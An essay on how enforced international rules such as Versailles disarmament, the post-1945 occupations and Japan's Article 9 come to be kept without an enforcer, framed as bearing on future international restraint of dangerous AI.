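# How enforced international rules become self-sustaining practice, and whether restraint on dangerous AI could

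## What it means for a rule to be internalized, and how to tell

In the study of international politics, a norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor, such as a state, a company or a scientist. Some norms spread by persuasion. Others begin as a victor's terms, a treaty with inspectors or a threat, and outsiders penalize violations. That kind of enforcement rarely lasts, because occupying armies go home, inspectors lose their mandate and coalitions lose interest. What happens next varies. Germany abandoned the disarmament that the Allies imposed on it after the First World War, while Japan and West Germany, which the Allies disarmed after the Second, kept much of their restraint for decades after regaining sovereignty.

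If a state obeys a rule only because others force it to, it should stop once the force is gone. If it continues, one explanation is internalization, the process by which actors come to keep a rule because they accept it or have built it into their institutions, rather than because someone enforces it. But the state may also have no wish to do the forbidden thing, it may fear that its neighbours would follow if it broke the rule, or a new enforcer may have replaced the old one unnoticed. These explanations are hard to tell apart because they all produce the same behaviour. The question also bears on proposals to restrain dangerous artificial intelligence, since no existing world authority could police such restraint indefinitely.

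### The life cycle of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), divides the life of a norm into three stages, and most later work on the subject starts from this model. In the first stage, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" with strong views about how their community ought to behave try to win governments over. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade military commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. In the second stage, the cascade, adoption speeds up, and governments sign on less because of pressure at home than because other governments have done so. They want to belong and to be well thought of, and foreign approval strengthens their standing with their own citizens.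 In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted, conform almost automatically and stop arguing about it in public, much as few people now debate whether women should vote.

Finnemore and Sikkink place a tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade, and they think it rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Their main example is women's suffrage. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty countries, about a third of the states then existing, to give women the vote, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Every country that acted before 1930 did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but later adopters often faced no such pressure. Support for banning landmines spread faster. About 60 states backed a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

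The one-third threshold is a rule of thumb, and its inventors present it as one. They concede that nobody had explained why norms tip or could predict when one would. They also think it matters which states make up the third, since a ban on landmines means little without countries that make them. For rules that began with enforcement, the larger limitation is that the tipping point describes only adoption. A government can join a cascade and sign the treaty but never do what it requires. Crowley-Vigneau (2020), in *Norm Implementation*, criticizes constructivists, the scholars who hold that shared ideas shape what states want, for studying in detail how norms win adoption and then largely assuming that compliance would follow. The tipping point also doesn't fit a defeated country under occupation, which has no cascade to join.

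The last stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's model matters most here, especially the carriers they identify in it. Professions are one carrier. Medical training teaches doctors to value life above all else, while military training teaches soldiers to sacrifice it for certain strategic goals. Lawyers, ecologists and economists also bring their training into the agencies that hire them, so as bureaucracies hire more professionals, policy comes to reflect their professional biases. When governments agreed to clean up the Mediterranean, ecologists persuaded them to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. Habit is another carrier. Officials who work together on technical tasks for long enough may come to trust one another, which is how an earlier generation of scholars expected European integration to proceed.

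None of these carriers depends on a president or a public with strong moral feelings about the rule. They can also work against a norm, as when World Bank economists resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

### Why anyone obeys

Imposed rules don't begin with persuasion, as the life cycle does, so it helps to ask why an actor obeys any rule at all. Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* gives three possible reasons, each of which leads to a different prediction.

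An actor who obeys out of coercion fears punishment and cares about the rule only as a guide to what will be punished. We would then expect heavy spending on surveillance, and poor compliance whenever the enforcer isn't watching. An actor who obeys out of self-interest thinks that compliance benefits him. He keeps recalculating and stops complying as soon as something else benefits him more. Legitimacy, in Hurd's sense, is the actor's belief that the rule ought to be obeyed. The actor has absorbed the rule into his idea of his own interests, so he complies by habit and needs special thought only to violate it. Hurd does not claim that a legitimate rule is a good one, and Finnemore and Sikkink point out that slaveholders believed slavery was proper.

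The organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen similarly distinguish two ways of deciding. Under a logic of consequences, people ask what they stand to gain or lose, while under a logic of appropriateness, they ask what someone in their position is supposed to do. Ted Hopf later added a logic of habit, for cases in which people act without deliberating.

Hurd thinks that most social structures, perhaps including every modern liberal democracy, begin in coercion or self-interest and may acquire legitimacy afterwards. But he also reports a common finding from research on organisations that coercion breeds resentment, so each use of it makes willing compliance less likely later. Both can be true, because enforcement may have to last until people have another reason to comply, while also making that reason harder to develop. Hurd does not work out when one effect outweighs the other,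 so we have to look to the historical cases for help.

In *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, the American international lawyer Koh (1999) uses driving to distinguish compliance from internalization. A driver who slows from 100 miles an hour to 60 on seeing a police car is complying, while one who keeps to the limit on an empty road has internalized it. Koh thinks people usually move from compliance to internalization for several reasons at once. Americans began to wear seatbelts because the police wrote tickets, belts saved lives and lowered insurance costs, campaigns urged them to, they thought of themselves as law-abiding, and carmakers fitted alarms that would not stop. He says his own children simply regard wearing a seatbelt as part of being law-abiding.

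Koh distinguishes three ways a country can internalize a norm. Internalization is social when the norm has so much public legitimacy that people generally follow it, political when elites accept it and press for it as government policy, and legal when executive action, legislation or court rulings bring it into domestic law. These can happen at different times and in any order. The United States led the drafting of the Genocide Convention in 1948 but did not ratify and implement it until November 1988, long after the norm had wide public support.

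An episode from 1992 shows that legal internalization can change what officials do without much conviction behind it. American policy at the time was to send back Haitian refugees caught on the high seas but to bring those who reached US waters ashore for a hearing. In November the Coast Guard stopped a boat ten miles off Florida and began planning to return the passengers. Then someone pointed a Justice Department official to a legal opinion from 1988, the year the United States extended its territorial sea from three miles to twelve. After consulting the State and Justice Departments, the Coast Guard brought the boat in, and nobody involved had to change their mind about refugees to reach that decision.

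The same policy also shows how far law can fall short. The United States had accepted a treaty obligation not to return refugees to their persecutors, and Congress had written it into statute. Koh and his students sued to apply it to Haitians stopped on the high seas, but they lost in the Supreme Court.

### Playing the part and meaning it

A government official may follow a rule faithfully without having thought about whether it is right. Checkel's *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (2005) allows for this. It considers three mechanisms by which international bodies change the people who work in them: strategic calculation, role playing and "normative suasion". An official who calculates responds to rewards and penalties. One who plays a role does what he has learned a member of his committee or ministry does. In normative suasion, the official is convinced by argument.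 Checkel's *Social Mechanisms and the Quality of Cooperation* (2004) connects persuasion with "deep cooperation", a change in what people want or how they see themselves.

The role player and the convert usually look alike, but their behaviour should differ when the setting changes. Someone who kept a rule because that was how his office did things may drop it quickly once the office is reorganised or a new minister expects something else, whereas a convert has a reason to resist. Roles can still be durable, because an institution can teach them to each new recruit without having to persuade him that the rule is right.

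Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, doubts that conviction is needed to explain compliance, even when it lasts. The European Union and NATO made membership conditional on democracy and human rights, and he argues that this condition was necessary for sustained compliance in the Central and Eastern European countries that had violated those norms. He treats socialization as reinforcement, which works if international and domestic incentives, on balance, favour the rule over an extended period. A state could therefore comply for years because it is still being rewarded.

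### Accepted and still disputed

García Iommi's *Norm internalisation revisited* (2019) argues that people go on disputing how a norm applies after states have internalized it, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink expect public argument to die down. She draws on Antje Wiener's theory of contestation, meaning open dispute over what a norm means, when it applies or whether it is valid. By her definition, states have internalized a norm when it has formal validity, social recognition and cultural validation among the people it concerns. Roughly, this means that it stands in law, the relevant group treats it as a norm, and it makes sense to them in light of their own experience. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee "almost automatic" compliance. She also adds a fourth stage to Finnemore and Sikkink's three, regression, in which a norm becomes obsolete, changes or gives way to another. Her test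 case is the prohibition of torture.

The objection is somewhat narrower than it sounds, because Finnemore and Sikkink already insisted on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to influence, and they expected new norms to compete with established ones. But García Iommi does change what one should look for. If a country can stop accepting a rule it once accepted, then good compliance at one point in time is little evidence that the rule will last. An argument about a rule is also no longer evidence in itself that the rule has failed, since it matters what the argument is about. A government that claims its conduct falls outside a prohibition still accepts the prohibition, at least formally, while one that calls the prohibition a mistake is attacking it.

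The problem with her approach is that if neither violations nor disputes count against internalization, it is hard to say what would. It is probably sensible to record acceptance and compliance separately, and to expect some rules to have high acceptance but low compliance, or the reverse.

### An inequality for sorting the explanations

It helps to have one frame in which all these explanations can appear together. The inequality below is this reference's own illustration, though its first part is the ordinary logic of deterrence that Hurd describes, in which an actor weighs a benefit against a punishment multiplied by its probability. A state breaks a rule when

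B > pS + R + D + M

B is what the state gains by breaking the rule. S is the punishment outsiders would inflict and p is the chance that they inflict it, so pS is the expected punishment. S includes any reward they would withdraw. R is the harm to the state from rivals doing the same in return. D is the legal and political damage at home, such as lawsuits, resignations and lost elections. M is the decision-makers' own aversion to the act.

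Take a state that would gain 10 by breaking a rule some outside power enforces.

| Situation | B | pS | R | D + M | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enforcer is present | 10 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 | The state keeps the rule |
| The enforcer leaves | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | The state breaks it |
| The enforcer has left, but D + M has grown | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | The state keeps the rule |

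The top and bottom rows have the same total, so an observer who saw only behaviour could not tell the occupied state from the one that had internalized the rule. Hurd therefore refuses to infer motives from compliance rates, however high.

Timing also matters because, with R at 1, the state needs D + M to be at least 9 when the enforcer leaves. If the domestic costs have risen from 2 to 6 by then, the rule fails even though internalization is well under way. The state in the bottom row could still break the rule later if a war or a new rival raised B to 12, just as it would have under enforcement.

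The schools of thought differ mainly over which term matters most. Realists, who explain international politics by power, attribute compliance almost entirely to pS. In Koh's summary of their view, Iraq came to respect Kuwait's borders because other countries drove its army out. Rational-choice scholars add R, which brings in self-enforcing arrangements. These are rules that each party keeps, whatever it thinks of them, because it expects the others to retaliate or defect too if it defects. Schimmelfennig weighs foreign incentives against costs and benefits at home. Koh's lawyers and standard procedures belong mostly in D. Legitimacy and persuasion belong in M, and Checkel's role player doesn't fit neatly into either D or M.

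The inequality works poorly when a rule is strongly internalized. On Hurd's account, an actor who accepts a rule sees his own interests differently, so B shrinks too, and a government that never considers the forbidden option never estimates B. That is closer to what people mean when they call the ban on using nuclear or chemical weapons a taboo, a prohibition so strong that the act seems unthinkable or shameful. The terms also affect one another. An occupier can raise D by writing a constitution and lower M by causing resentment. Nobody can measure any of these quantities in real units. The inequality is useful mainly for asking which cost a piece of evidence concerns.

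### Four tests

Hurd goes through five ways of finding out why states obey, among them counting violations, asking leaders for their reasons and studying their excuses, and judges all of them imperfect. Four questions, each aimed at a different part of the inequality, make the cases easier to compare:

- Does the rule hold when the enforcer leaves?
- Does it hold when breaking it would pay?
- Do decision-makers reject the forbidden option as wrong, or merely as costly?
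- Do violators hide what they do and deny it?

When an enforcer leaves, pS drops out of the sum, and the date of departure is sometimes known. But it can be hard to be sure that the enforcer has really left. An occupier that stays on as an ally and protector still has a good deal it could withhold. Even after a complete departure, continued compliance may reflect fear of what rivals would do rather than acceptance of the rule.

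Temptation matters because a rule against something nobody wants to do is easy to keep. Hurd's example is respect for borders. Canada could not stop an American invasion whatever it spent on defence, and many borders in Western Europe have few defences. Yet by his count in 1999, conquest had eliminated only one recognised state since 1945, South Vietnam. Fear of defeat cannot explain this restraint. Self-interest might, since conquest may not be profitable when a country's wealth lies in services. Hurd replies that self-interested governments would keep checking whether it was profitable, and that foreign ministries hardly ever do. This is plausible, but he supports it with a general appeal to what is known about foreign-policy decisions, and a sceptic would want evidence from government records.

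Files are also the best evidence on whether officials thought an act wrong. Papers that officials wrote for one another at the time deserve more weight than leaders' later accounts, which are unreliable because some leaders want to look principled and others want to look shrewd. The fact that no adviser ever raised an option would be stronger evidence still if silence weren't so easy to misread. Finnemore and Sikkink note that *International Organization*, the journal in which they were writing, had published only one article on any issue of gender or women in its first fifty years. They suggest that authors had internalized a norm against the subject so thoroughly that it didn't occur to them to submit anything. They may be right, but the journal's record would look the same if authors just weren't interested in the subject.

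Concealment and excuses show that a violator knows about the norm. When the United States explained why it had to keep landmines in Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took the explanation as a sign of the emerging norm, because without a norm there would have been nothing to explain. But violators may also hide what they do because they fear punishment, as burglars do, so denial is better evidence of internalization where punishment is unlikely. Even then, it mainly shows what the violator expects others to think, and he may not have accepted the rule himself.

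## Why the 1919 disarmament of Germany failed and the settlements after 1945 lasted

Germany's disarmament after the First World War is an unusually clear test of what happens when an enforcer leaves. The victors wrote numerical limits into a treaty, sent inspectors to check them and withdrew the inspectors in January 1927. Eight years later the German government announced an army of 36 divisions, although the treaty allowed only ten. West Germany and Japan kept far better to the limits they accepted after 1945.

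### Disarmament under inspection

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, including no more than 4,000 officers, and restricted it to keeping order at home and controlling the frontiers. It also required Germany to dissolve the General Staff, which had planned its wars. The summary in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V of the Versailles Treaty* (1919) also lists an end to conscription, a ban on any air force and a demilitarized Rhineland, along Germany's western border. *Primary Documents*, a guide to the treaty, adds bans on tanks, gas, heavy artillery and submarines. The drafters foresaw some evasions, so they capped the number of policemen, customs officers and forest guards and forbade Germany to assemble them for military training.

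The Germans had expected disarmament to be more mutual. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968) points out that in 1918 Germany agreed to an armistice based on President Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points rather than surrendering unconditionally. The fourth point called for guarantees "given and taken" that countries would reduce their armaments, which Burns and Urquidi read as an obligation on both sides. The German delegation offered to accept the main ideas of the military clauses, including the end of conscription, if Germany could join the League of Nations at once and other states gave up conscription within two years (U.S. State Department, Office of the Historian, *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army*). The Allies replied that Germany must disarm first and unconditionally, though they described its disarmament as one of the "first steps" towards a general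 reduction.

No general reduction in arms followed. Germany's neighbours already had the weapons it was giving up, so they had no restraint to abandon if Germany rearmed. This removed most of R, the term in the previous section's inequality for the harm a state suffers when its rivals do the same in return.

Germany's compliance was late and partial from the start. It missed the March 1920 deadline for reducing its army to 100,000 men, and the Allies conditionally extended the deadline to January 1921. In August 1920 the German parliament wrote the limit into national law, which is legal internalization in Koh's sense. But a decree that same month gave the head of the army directorate the powers of a commander in chief, and the Allies insisted that Germany cancel the decree. In 1925 the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, which ran the inspections, complained of obstruction, concealed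 weapons and the military training of young people (Auckland Star, *Arms in Germany*, 1925). The German army also secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, beyond the inspectors' reach.

Even the army the treaty permitted caused trouble. In 1926 the Allied ambassadors who oversaw the treaty limited senior officers to a fifth of the officer corps and non-commissioned officers to a quarter of the enlisted men. They presumably worried that a small army full of leaders could quickly become a large one.

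The inspectors left on 31 January 1927 under an agreement with Germany (Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, 1927). Marshal Foch of France announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *International Momentous Transition* said this was untrue and that Foch knew it. In the magazine's view, the Allies had decided that Germany was weak enough for France to be safe, and that nobody could hold a great republic to the letter of the treaty forever. Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, was more careful in 1928. He said only that the governments considered the commission's work "on the whole satisfactory and adequate", and that the League was now responsible for investigating any new breach (Hansard, *Peace Treaties Disarmament*).

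The commission's report was much less reassuring, and the governments kept it secret. *Germany's Obligations*, a newspaper report from 1933, says that a Belgian senator finally got parts of it published. The inspectors had described hidden arms, a militarized police force, new fortifications, and an army that recruited within the treaty's limits but used regulations written for the forces of a great power. In March 1931, four years after the inspectors went home, the ambassadors were still not satisfied with the results on the size of the army.

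On 16 March 1935 Adolf Hitler gave the British, French, Italian and Polish ambassadors the text of a law restoring conscription. The League Council condemned Germany a month later, with only Denmark abstaining, and Germany protested that the members had no right to judge it. In March 1936 German troops marched into the demilitarized Rhineland, and neither France nor Britain drove them out.

Germany began evading the limits more than a decade before Hitler took power, while inspectors were still in the country, so the failure can't all be blamed on him. In the 1930s the government stopped hiding its rearmament. Until then, fear of punishment had probably kept it small and secret, as we would expect from a state that complied because it was coerced. There is little sign that the officials who ran the army ever thought the limits were right.

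### Occupation as a design for changing a society

The Allies occupied part of Germany after 1918 but didn't try to remake it. *Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein 2004) distinguishes a security occupation, which only aims to stop a country from becoming a threat, from a comprehensive occupation, which also builds a political system and an economy. The occupation of the Rhineland, by about 150,000 troops, was a security occupation. France briefly supported independence for the region, Britain worried about French ambitions as much as German ones, and the United States mostly wanted to leave. The occupation was supposed to last fifteen years but ended in 1930.

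American troops entering the Rhineland expected hatred and found hardly any, so German hostility does not explain this failure, at least not at first. The army later concluded that it had lacked the training and organization to govern nearly a million civilians. During the Second World War, by contrast, the United States set up schools at Yale, Virginia and other universities to teach future occupation officials the languages, history and culture of Germany and Japan.

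The occupations that followed were comprehensive. By Edelstein's figures, the Western powers put about 400,000 troops into West Germany and the United States put 450,000 into Japan at the start, and both occupations lasted until 1952. Courts at Nuremberg and Tokyo tried the wartime leaders. The Americans barred about 200,000 Japanese from public office, and in their zone of Germany they removed people associated with the Nazi Party from significant political posts. They also pressed for changes in the schools, and in Japan a land reform turned many tenants into owners. Article 9 of Japan's new constitution renounces war.

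The Americans governed Japan and Germany quite differently. In Japan they kept the emperor and ruled through the existing bureaucracy, largely because few Americans knew the language or the country. In their zone of Germany they governed directly until they could train enough Germans without Nazi records. Edelstein concludes that the choice between direct and indirect rule wasn't critical, since both occupations succeeded. It is also hard to credit the German success mainly to the purge of Nazis, because the occupiers had abandoned it by 1949, when they needed experienced people to rebuild the country.

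Economic policy was reversed in a similar way. At first the Americans were inclined to limit German and Japanese industry, and they began to encourage it only after the Cold War had started. Japan paid twice as much towards the costs of the occupation as it received in American aid, so the policy was not simply charity. Self-government returned gradually and depended on cooperation. The Federal Republic was founded in 1949, three years before the occupation formally ended, but the Americans kept considerable control over its foreign and military policy until then.

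These reforms mattered for the military settlement because they changed who would lose if it were undone. Berger argues in *Norms, Identity, and National Security in Germany and Japan* that the two countries developed their antimilitarism, a distrust of armed force and of the military as a tool of policy, through bargaining between parties that disagreed. The bargains were precarious at first, and some of those who made them hoped to reverse them as soon as they could. Between 1945 and 1960, the bargains became part of the political system. For example, requiring a two-thirds majority to revise the constitution protects a compromise even after the balance of power between the parties has shifted. Politicians also had to justify each compromise to their supporters, so they reinterpreted the past to make the compromise seem right.

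### What Germans told the surveyors

If defeat had been enough to change people's minds, the change should appear in the surveys that the Office of Military Government, United States (OMGUS) carried out in its zone of Germany and in Berlin. German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)* gives the results for a question that asked whether National Socialism had been a bad idea or a good idea badly carried out.

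| Survey | A good idea badly carried out | A bad idea |
|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | 53% | 41% |
| July 1946 | 42% | 48% |
| August 1947 | 55% | 35% |

After more than two years of occupation, with the main Nuremberg trial over and the regime's crimes widely known, the first answer was slightly more common than at the start. It was most common among people under 30, 68% of whom chose it in August 1947.

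German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–48)* also found that about four in ten Germans in the American zone felt some races were more fit to rule than others. Large majorities preferred a government that guaranteed jobs to one that promoted personal liberty. The share willing to accept German responsibility for the war kept falling.

The phrase "a good idea badly carried out" is loose, and someone who chose it may have been thinking of full employment in the 1930s rather than conquest or murder. The samples ranged from 365 people in the first survey to 4,000 in January 1948, so small changes between surveys mean little. The true figures could have been higher, because people answering a foreign army's questions had some reason to hide their sympathy for its enemy. The surveys also did not ask directly about disarmament, and a German could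 think well of the early Hitler years and still never want another war.

Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the settlement lasted because Germans had accepted the victors' view of their past. The institutions came first, and most of the change in opinion must have come later.

### Comparing the explanations

Historians and political scientists have offered at least six reasons for the difference between the two settlements. Nearly all of them fit.

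| Possible cause | Germany after 1918 | West Germany and Japan after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat | Armistice on negotiated terms | Unconditional surrender |
| Occupation | The Rhineland, 1918–30 | The whole country, 1945–52 |
| Common threat | None that victors and Germans agreed on | The Soviet Union |
| Economy | Reparations, then a depression | Recovery with American help |
| Party that owned the settlement | No major party | Governing conservatives |
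| Substitute for national arms | None | Alliance with the United States |

Length of occupation is the easiest explanation to discard. The Rhineland occupation lasted about twelve years, compared with seven in West Germany and Japan, and American troops stayed in Haiti from 1915 to 1934 with few lasting benefits. Changing institutions may well take time, but a long occupation does little if the occupier isn't using it to change them.

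The completeness of defeat is a more plausible explanation. Total defeat in 1945 discredited the old regimes and left nobody able to claim that the army could have won. But harsh surrender terms are not enough to make a settlement last. Burns and Urquidi describe the armistice that Turkey signed in October 1918 as equivalent to unconditional surrender, with immediate demobilization. Yet the Allies who occupied Istanbul met popular resistance, gave up their plan to make it an international city, and left in 1923.

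Prosperity probably helped too, though more by sustaining the settlement than by creating it. German confidence in American efforts to rebuild the country fell from 70% in 1945 to 44% in 1947, then rose to 55% in January 1948. The surveyors thought the rise might be due to the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe. But the Weimar Republic (1919–1933) also had several more prosperous years in the mid-1920s, and the inspectors' complaints date from those same years.

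Edelstein considers the Soviet threat the most important factor. It gave the Americans a reason to stay and the occupied populations a reason to let them. Yoshida Shigeru, Japan's prime minister for much of the occupation, was sceptical of the democratic reforms but wrote in his memoirs that the Americans had saved Japan from being divided like Germany or Korea. Edelstein notes that Stalin may already have given up on Japan, so the fear mattered more than the actual danger. John McCloy, who headed the American administration in West Germany from 1949, recalled that Berliners, with the Soviets close by, thought the Americans could do no wrong, while Germans further west tended to criticize them.

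This is good evidence that the threat made people welcome American protection, but much weaker evidence that it made them accept the moral case against their old regime. In August 1947, 62% of West Berliners called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out, compared with 50% of Bavarians, who lived further from the danger. The threat also gave both countries an obvious reason to rearm, and the Americans wanted them to. *To Dictate the Peace*, a dissertation on military occupations, lists rearmament among the burdensome terms that Japanese politicians resisted between 1945 and 1952. A common enemy can't fully explain military restraint, because on its own it encourages countries to arm.

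The alliance explains part of this puzzle. Versailles took away Germany's weapons and gave it no protector, so every German government had something to gain from rearming. After 1945 American protection reduced that gain, which is B in the inequality, and the threat of losing that protection made acting alone less attractive. Hyde-Price, in *New Directions*, calls NATO and European integration the scaffolding on which West Germany rebuilt itself. Once West Germany joined NATO, its military potential served the defence of the whole alliance, and its neighbours had less reason to fear it. The rule that lasted was also milder. It allowed West Germany to have an army again, provided it was part of an alliance, whereas Versailles had tried to keep Germany permanently weaker than its neighbours.

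Berger accepts that dependence on the United States explains how this military restraint began, but doubts that it explains why it continued. By the 1960s West Germany and Japan were rich enough to build much stronger forces, and the United States often pressed them to take on more. The domestic political risk of doing so helped to dissuade both countries, especially Japan. It mattered that Yoshida and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, could present reliance on the Americans as their own strategy for recovery and win elections with it. No large party in Weimar Germany could present the disarmament clauses that way. In 1939 the German government was still publishing an edition of the treaty under the title *Das Diktat von Versailles*, "the dictated peace of Versailles".

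The settlements after 1945 probably lasted because the alliance made restraint feasible and the governing parties then adopted it as their own policy. Both had to happen while the occupiers could still prevent a reversal. This judgement rests on three cases, and it would be more convincing if other occupations showed the same pattern.

### The wider record

Edelstein looked at 24 completed occupations since 1815 and judged seven to be successes, four mixed and thirteen failures. Six of the seven successes began during or just after the Second World War. Nine of the seventeen ambitious occupations were at least partly successful, compared with two of the seven security occupations.

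| Threat to the occupied country | Occupations | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External, and agreed on by both sides | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No agreed external threat | 11 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Internal | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The pattern looks very strong, but all seven cases in the first row come from the same few years, so they also share the same war and two superpowers. Edelstein counts the Japanese mainland and the Ryukyu Islands, which include Okinawa, as separate successes. There are too few cases for the usual statistical tests, and he acknowledges that a common threat, a need for help and a credible promise to leave can result from a successful occupation as well as cause it.

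His definition of success also doesn't suit this subject, because he counts an occupation as successful if it secures the occupier's interests at an acceptable cost, whether or not the occupied country internalizes restraint. By this definition, the Soviet occupation of North Korea succeeded because North Korea stayed in the communist bloc, even though the country invaded South Korea two years after the occupation ended.

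*Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) examines how long peace lasted after every ceasefire between states from 1914 to 2001. It found that peace lasted longer when the victor imposed a new regime on the loser. This effect faded over time if the new regime was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy. The strength of the ceasefire agreement made almost no difference. A ceasefire isn't a disarmament treaty, but this result fits the history of Versailles, where detailed clauses were little use against a government that wanted to escape them.

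Other work is less encouraging. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2023) finds, from two centuries of cases, that regime change makes civil war more likely and does not reduce the chance of conflict between the intervening state and its target. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke) finds that it damages relations between the two more often than it improves them. The disagreement probably comes partly from the samples. Lo and colleagues compare different endings to wars, while research on regime change in general also includes foreign-sponsored coups in peacetime, such as those in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, which have little in common with what happened to Japan.

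Monten and Downes's *Forced to Be Free* studied seventy cases of foreign-imposed regime change from the twentieth century and found that sponsoring elections and other democratic reforms was not enough to produce a democracy. Intervention had little success unless the country was already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. The Belfer Center's summary of their research, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, adds that interventions by democracies did no better than those by autocracies, and that removing a leader while leaving his institutions intact was the least promising approach. West Germany and Japan were favourable cases because they had industrial economies and little ethnic division.

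Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, finds this persuasive but thinks the choice of cases may affect the result. Monten and Downes count only interventions that removed the incumbent leader, which excludes Bosnia after the Dayton peace accords and El Salvador in the 1980s, where outside powers pushed for a new political system without deposing anyone. He also notes that efforts to build democratic institutions have a clear positive relationship with democracy in the raw data, but a much weaker one when the comparison is with similar countries that had no intervention. This comparison is fairer, but with so few cases it can easily miss a real effect.

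Germany was already industrial and fairly homogeneous in 1919, and it had an elected parliament, so these favourable conditions can't explain why disarmament failed then and the settlements after 1945 lasted.

West Germany and Japan prove that an imposed settlement can outlast an occupation, and the German surveys show that this can happen even when half the population starts out with some sympathy for the old regime. The two cases are poor evidence about which condition was essential, because both countries had almost all of the conditions at once, in the same years and under the same leading occupier. Even the Soviet threat may not have been necessary, since the one success outside that period, the occupation of France from 1815 to 1818, had no common external enemy.

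Treating 1952 as the date when the enforcer left is also a problem. The inspectors left Germany in 1927 and the troops had left by 1930, but American forces stayed in West Germany and Japan after the later occupations ended. The United States also continued to promise to defend both countries, though it could have withdrawn that promise at any time. Hyde-Price thinks Germany has had to face serious doubt about the promise only under President Donald Trump.

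## Japan's Article 9 and eighty years of antimilitarism

Japan has a written rule whose wording has not changed since it took effect in 1947, although Japanese restraint has not faced as clear a test as the one Germany failed after 1927. In Article 9 of the constitution, the Japanese people "forever renounce war as a sovereign right of the nation" and the threat or use of force to settle international disputes. In the second paragraph, they promise never to keep an army, navy, air force or any "other war potential", and they deny the state the right of belligerency.

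Read literally, Article 9 bars Japan from having a military, yet Japan has tanks, destroyers and fighter jets. So the survival of the article's text doesn't show how much of the rule the Japanese accepted.

### Who thought of it

In early February 1946 General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, gave his staff three points for a new constitution. One of them abolished war as a sovereign right, even for Japan's own security. Charles Kades, who led the drafting, cut the words about security because he thought every country had a right to defend itself. MacArthur later said that the idea of renouncing war came from the prime minister, Shidehara Kijūrō, at a private meeting on 24 January. Shidehara said much the same in his memoirs.

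Historians still disagree about whether to believe them. Shidehara's cabinet was drafting its own constitution at the time, which kept the armed forces, and the American text shocked his ministers. Yoshida Shigeru, then foreign minister, thought the suggestion was MacArthur's. MacArthur also had a motive for crediting a Japanese, since a constitution that foreigners had drafted in about a week was an awkward foundation for a democracy. Shidehara may have talked in general terms about renouncing war, and MacArthur may have turned this into a constitutional clause.

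The dispute matters politically because conservatives regard the article as a humiliation that the occupiers forced on Japan, while its defenders can reply that a Japanese prime minister proposed it. A parliamentary committee under Ashida Hitoshi also changed the text, adding the words "In order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph" to the start of the second paragraph. Some lawyers later argued that this allowed forces with other aims, such as self-defence.

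### A fixed text and a moving interpretation

The occupiers were the first to stretch Article 9. Within two weeks of the start of the Korean War in June 1950, MacArthur told the Japanese government to set up a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men to replace the American troops he was sending to Korea. In 1954 the reserve became the Self-Defense Forces. The government reasoned that every state may defend itself, so the minimum force needed for this is not the "war potential" that Article 9 bans. The upper house resolved in the same year that the forces would not go overseas.

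By then Japan's Socialists, trade unions, teachers and students were defending the article against conservatives who wanted to rewrite it. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament, and then a majority in a referendum. From 1955 the Socialists held just over a third of the lower house, enough to block an amendment. Conservatives founded the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) that year with revision among its aims. It has governed for most of the time since but has never got an amendment to a referendum.

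In 1960 the prime minister, Kishi Nobusuke, who had served in the wartime cabinet, brought a revised security treaty with the United States before the Diet. Police removed Socialist members who were obstructing the vote, the LDP approved the treaty without them, and hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated. The treaty took effect, but Kishi resigned. His successor, Ikeda Hayato, put constitutional revision aside and promised to double incomes, and the LDP won the next election comfortably. Later conservative leaders had seen that a fight over military policy could force a prime minister from office.

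Over the next two decades governments added limits that the constitution doesn't mention. In 1967 the prime minister, Satō Eisaku, declared that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or let them into the country. The Diet has endorsed these three non-nuclear principles in resolutions since 1971. Satō also restricted arms exports, and in 1976 Miki Takeo's government turned the restriction into a nearly complete ban and promised to keep defence spending within 1 percent of national output. Spending went slightly over that ceiling in 1987 but stayed close to it for decades. Governments breached or reinterpreted some of these limits, but Miyashita (2006), in *Where do norms come from?*, still takes them as a sign of strong pacifist feeling, because governments could not justify their defence policy without such limits.

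The ban on letting nuclear weapons into Japan was weaker than it looked. The United States would not disclose which of its ships carried them. In March 2010, an expert panel appointed by Japan's foreign minister reported that Japan had tacitly accepted port calls by such ships during the Cold War. Japanese governments had denied this for decades, presumably because they expected voters to object more than they did themselves.

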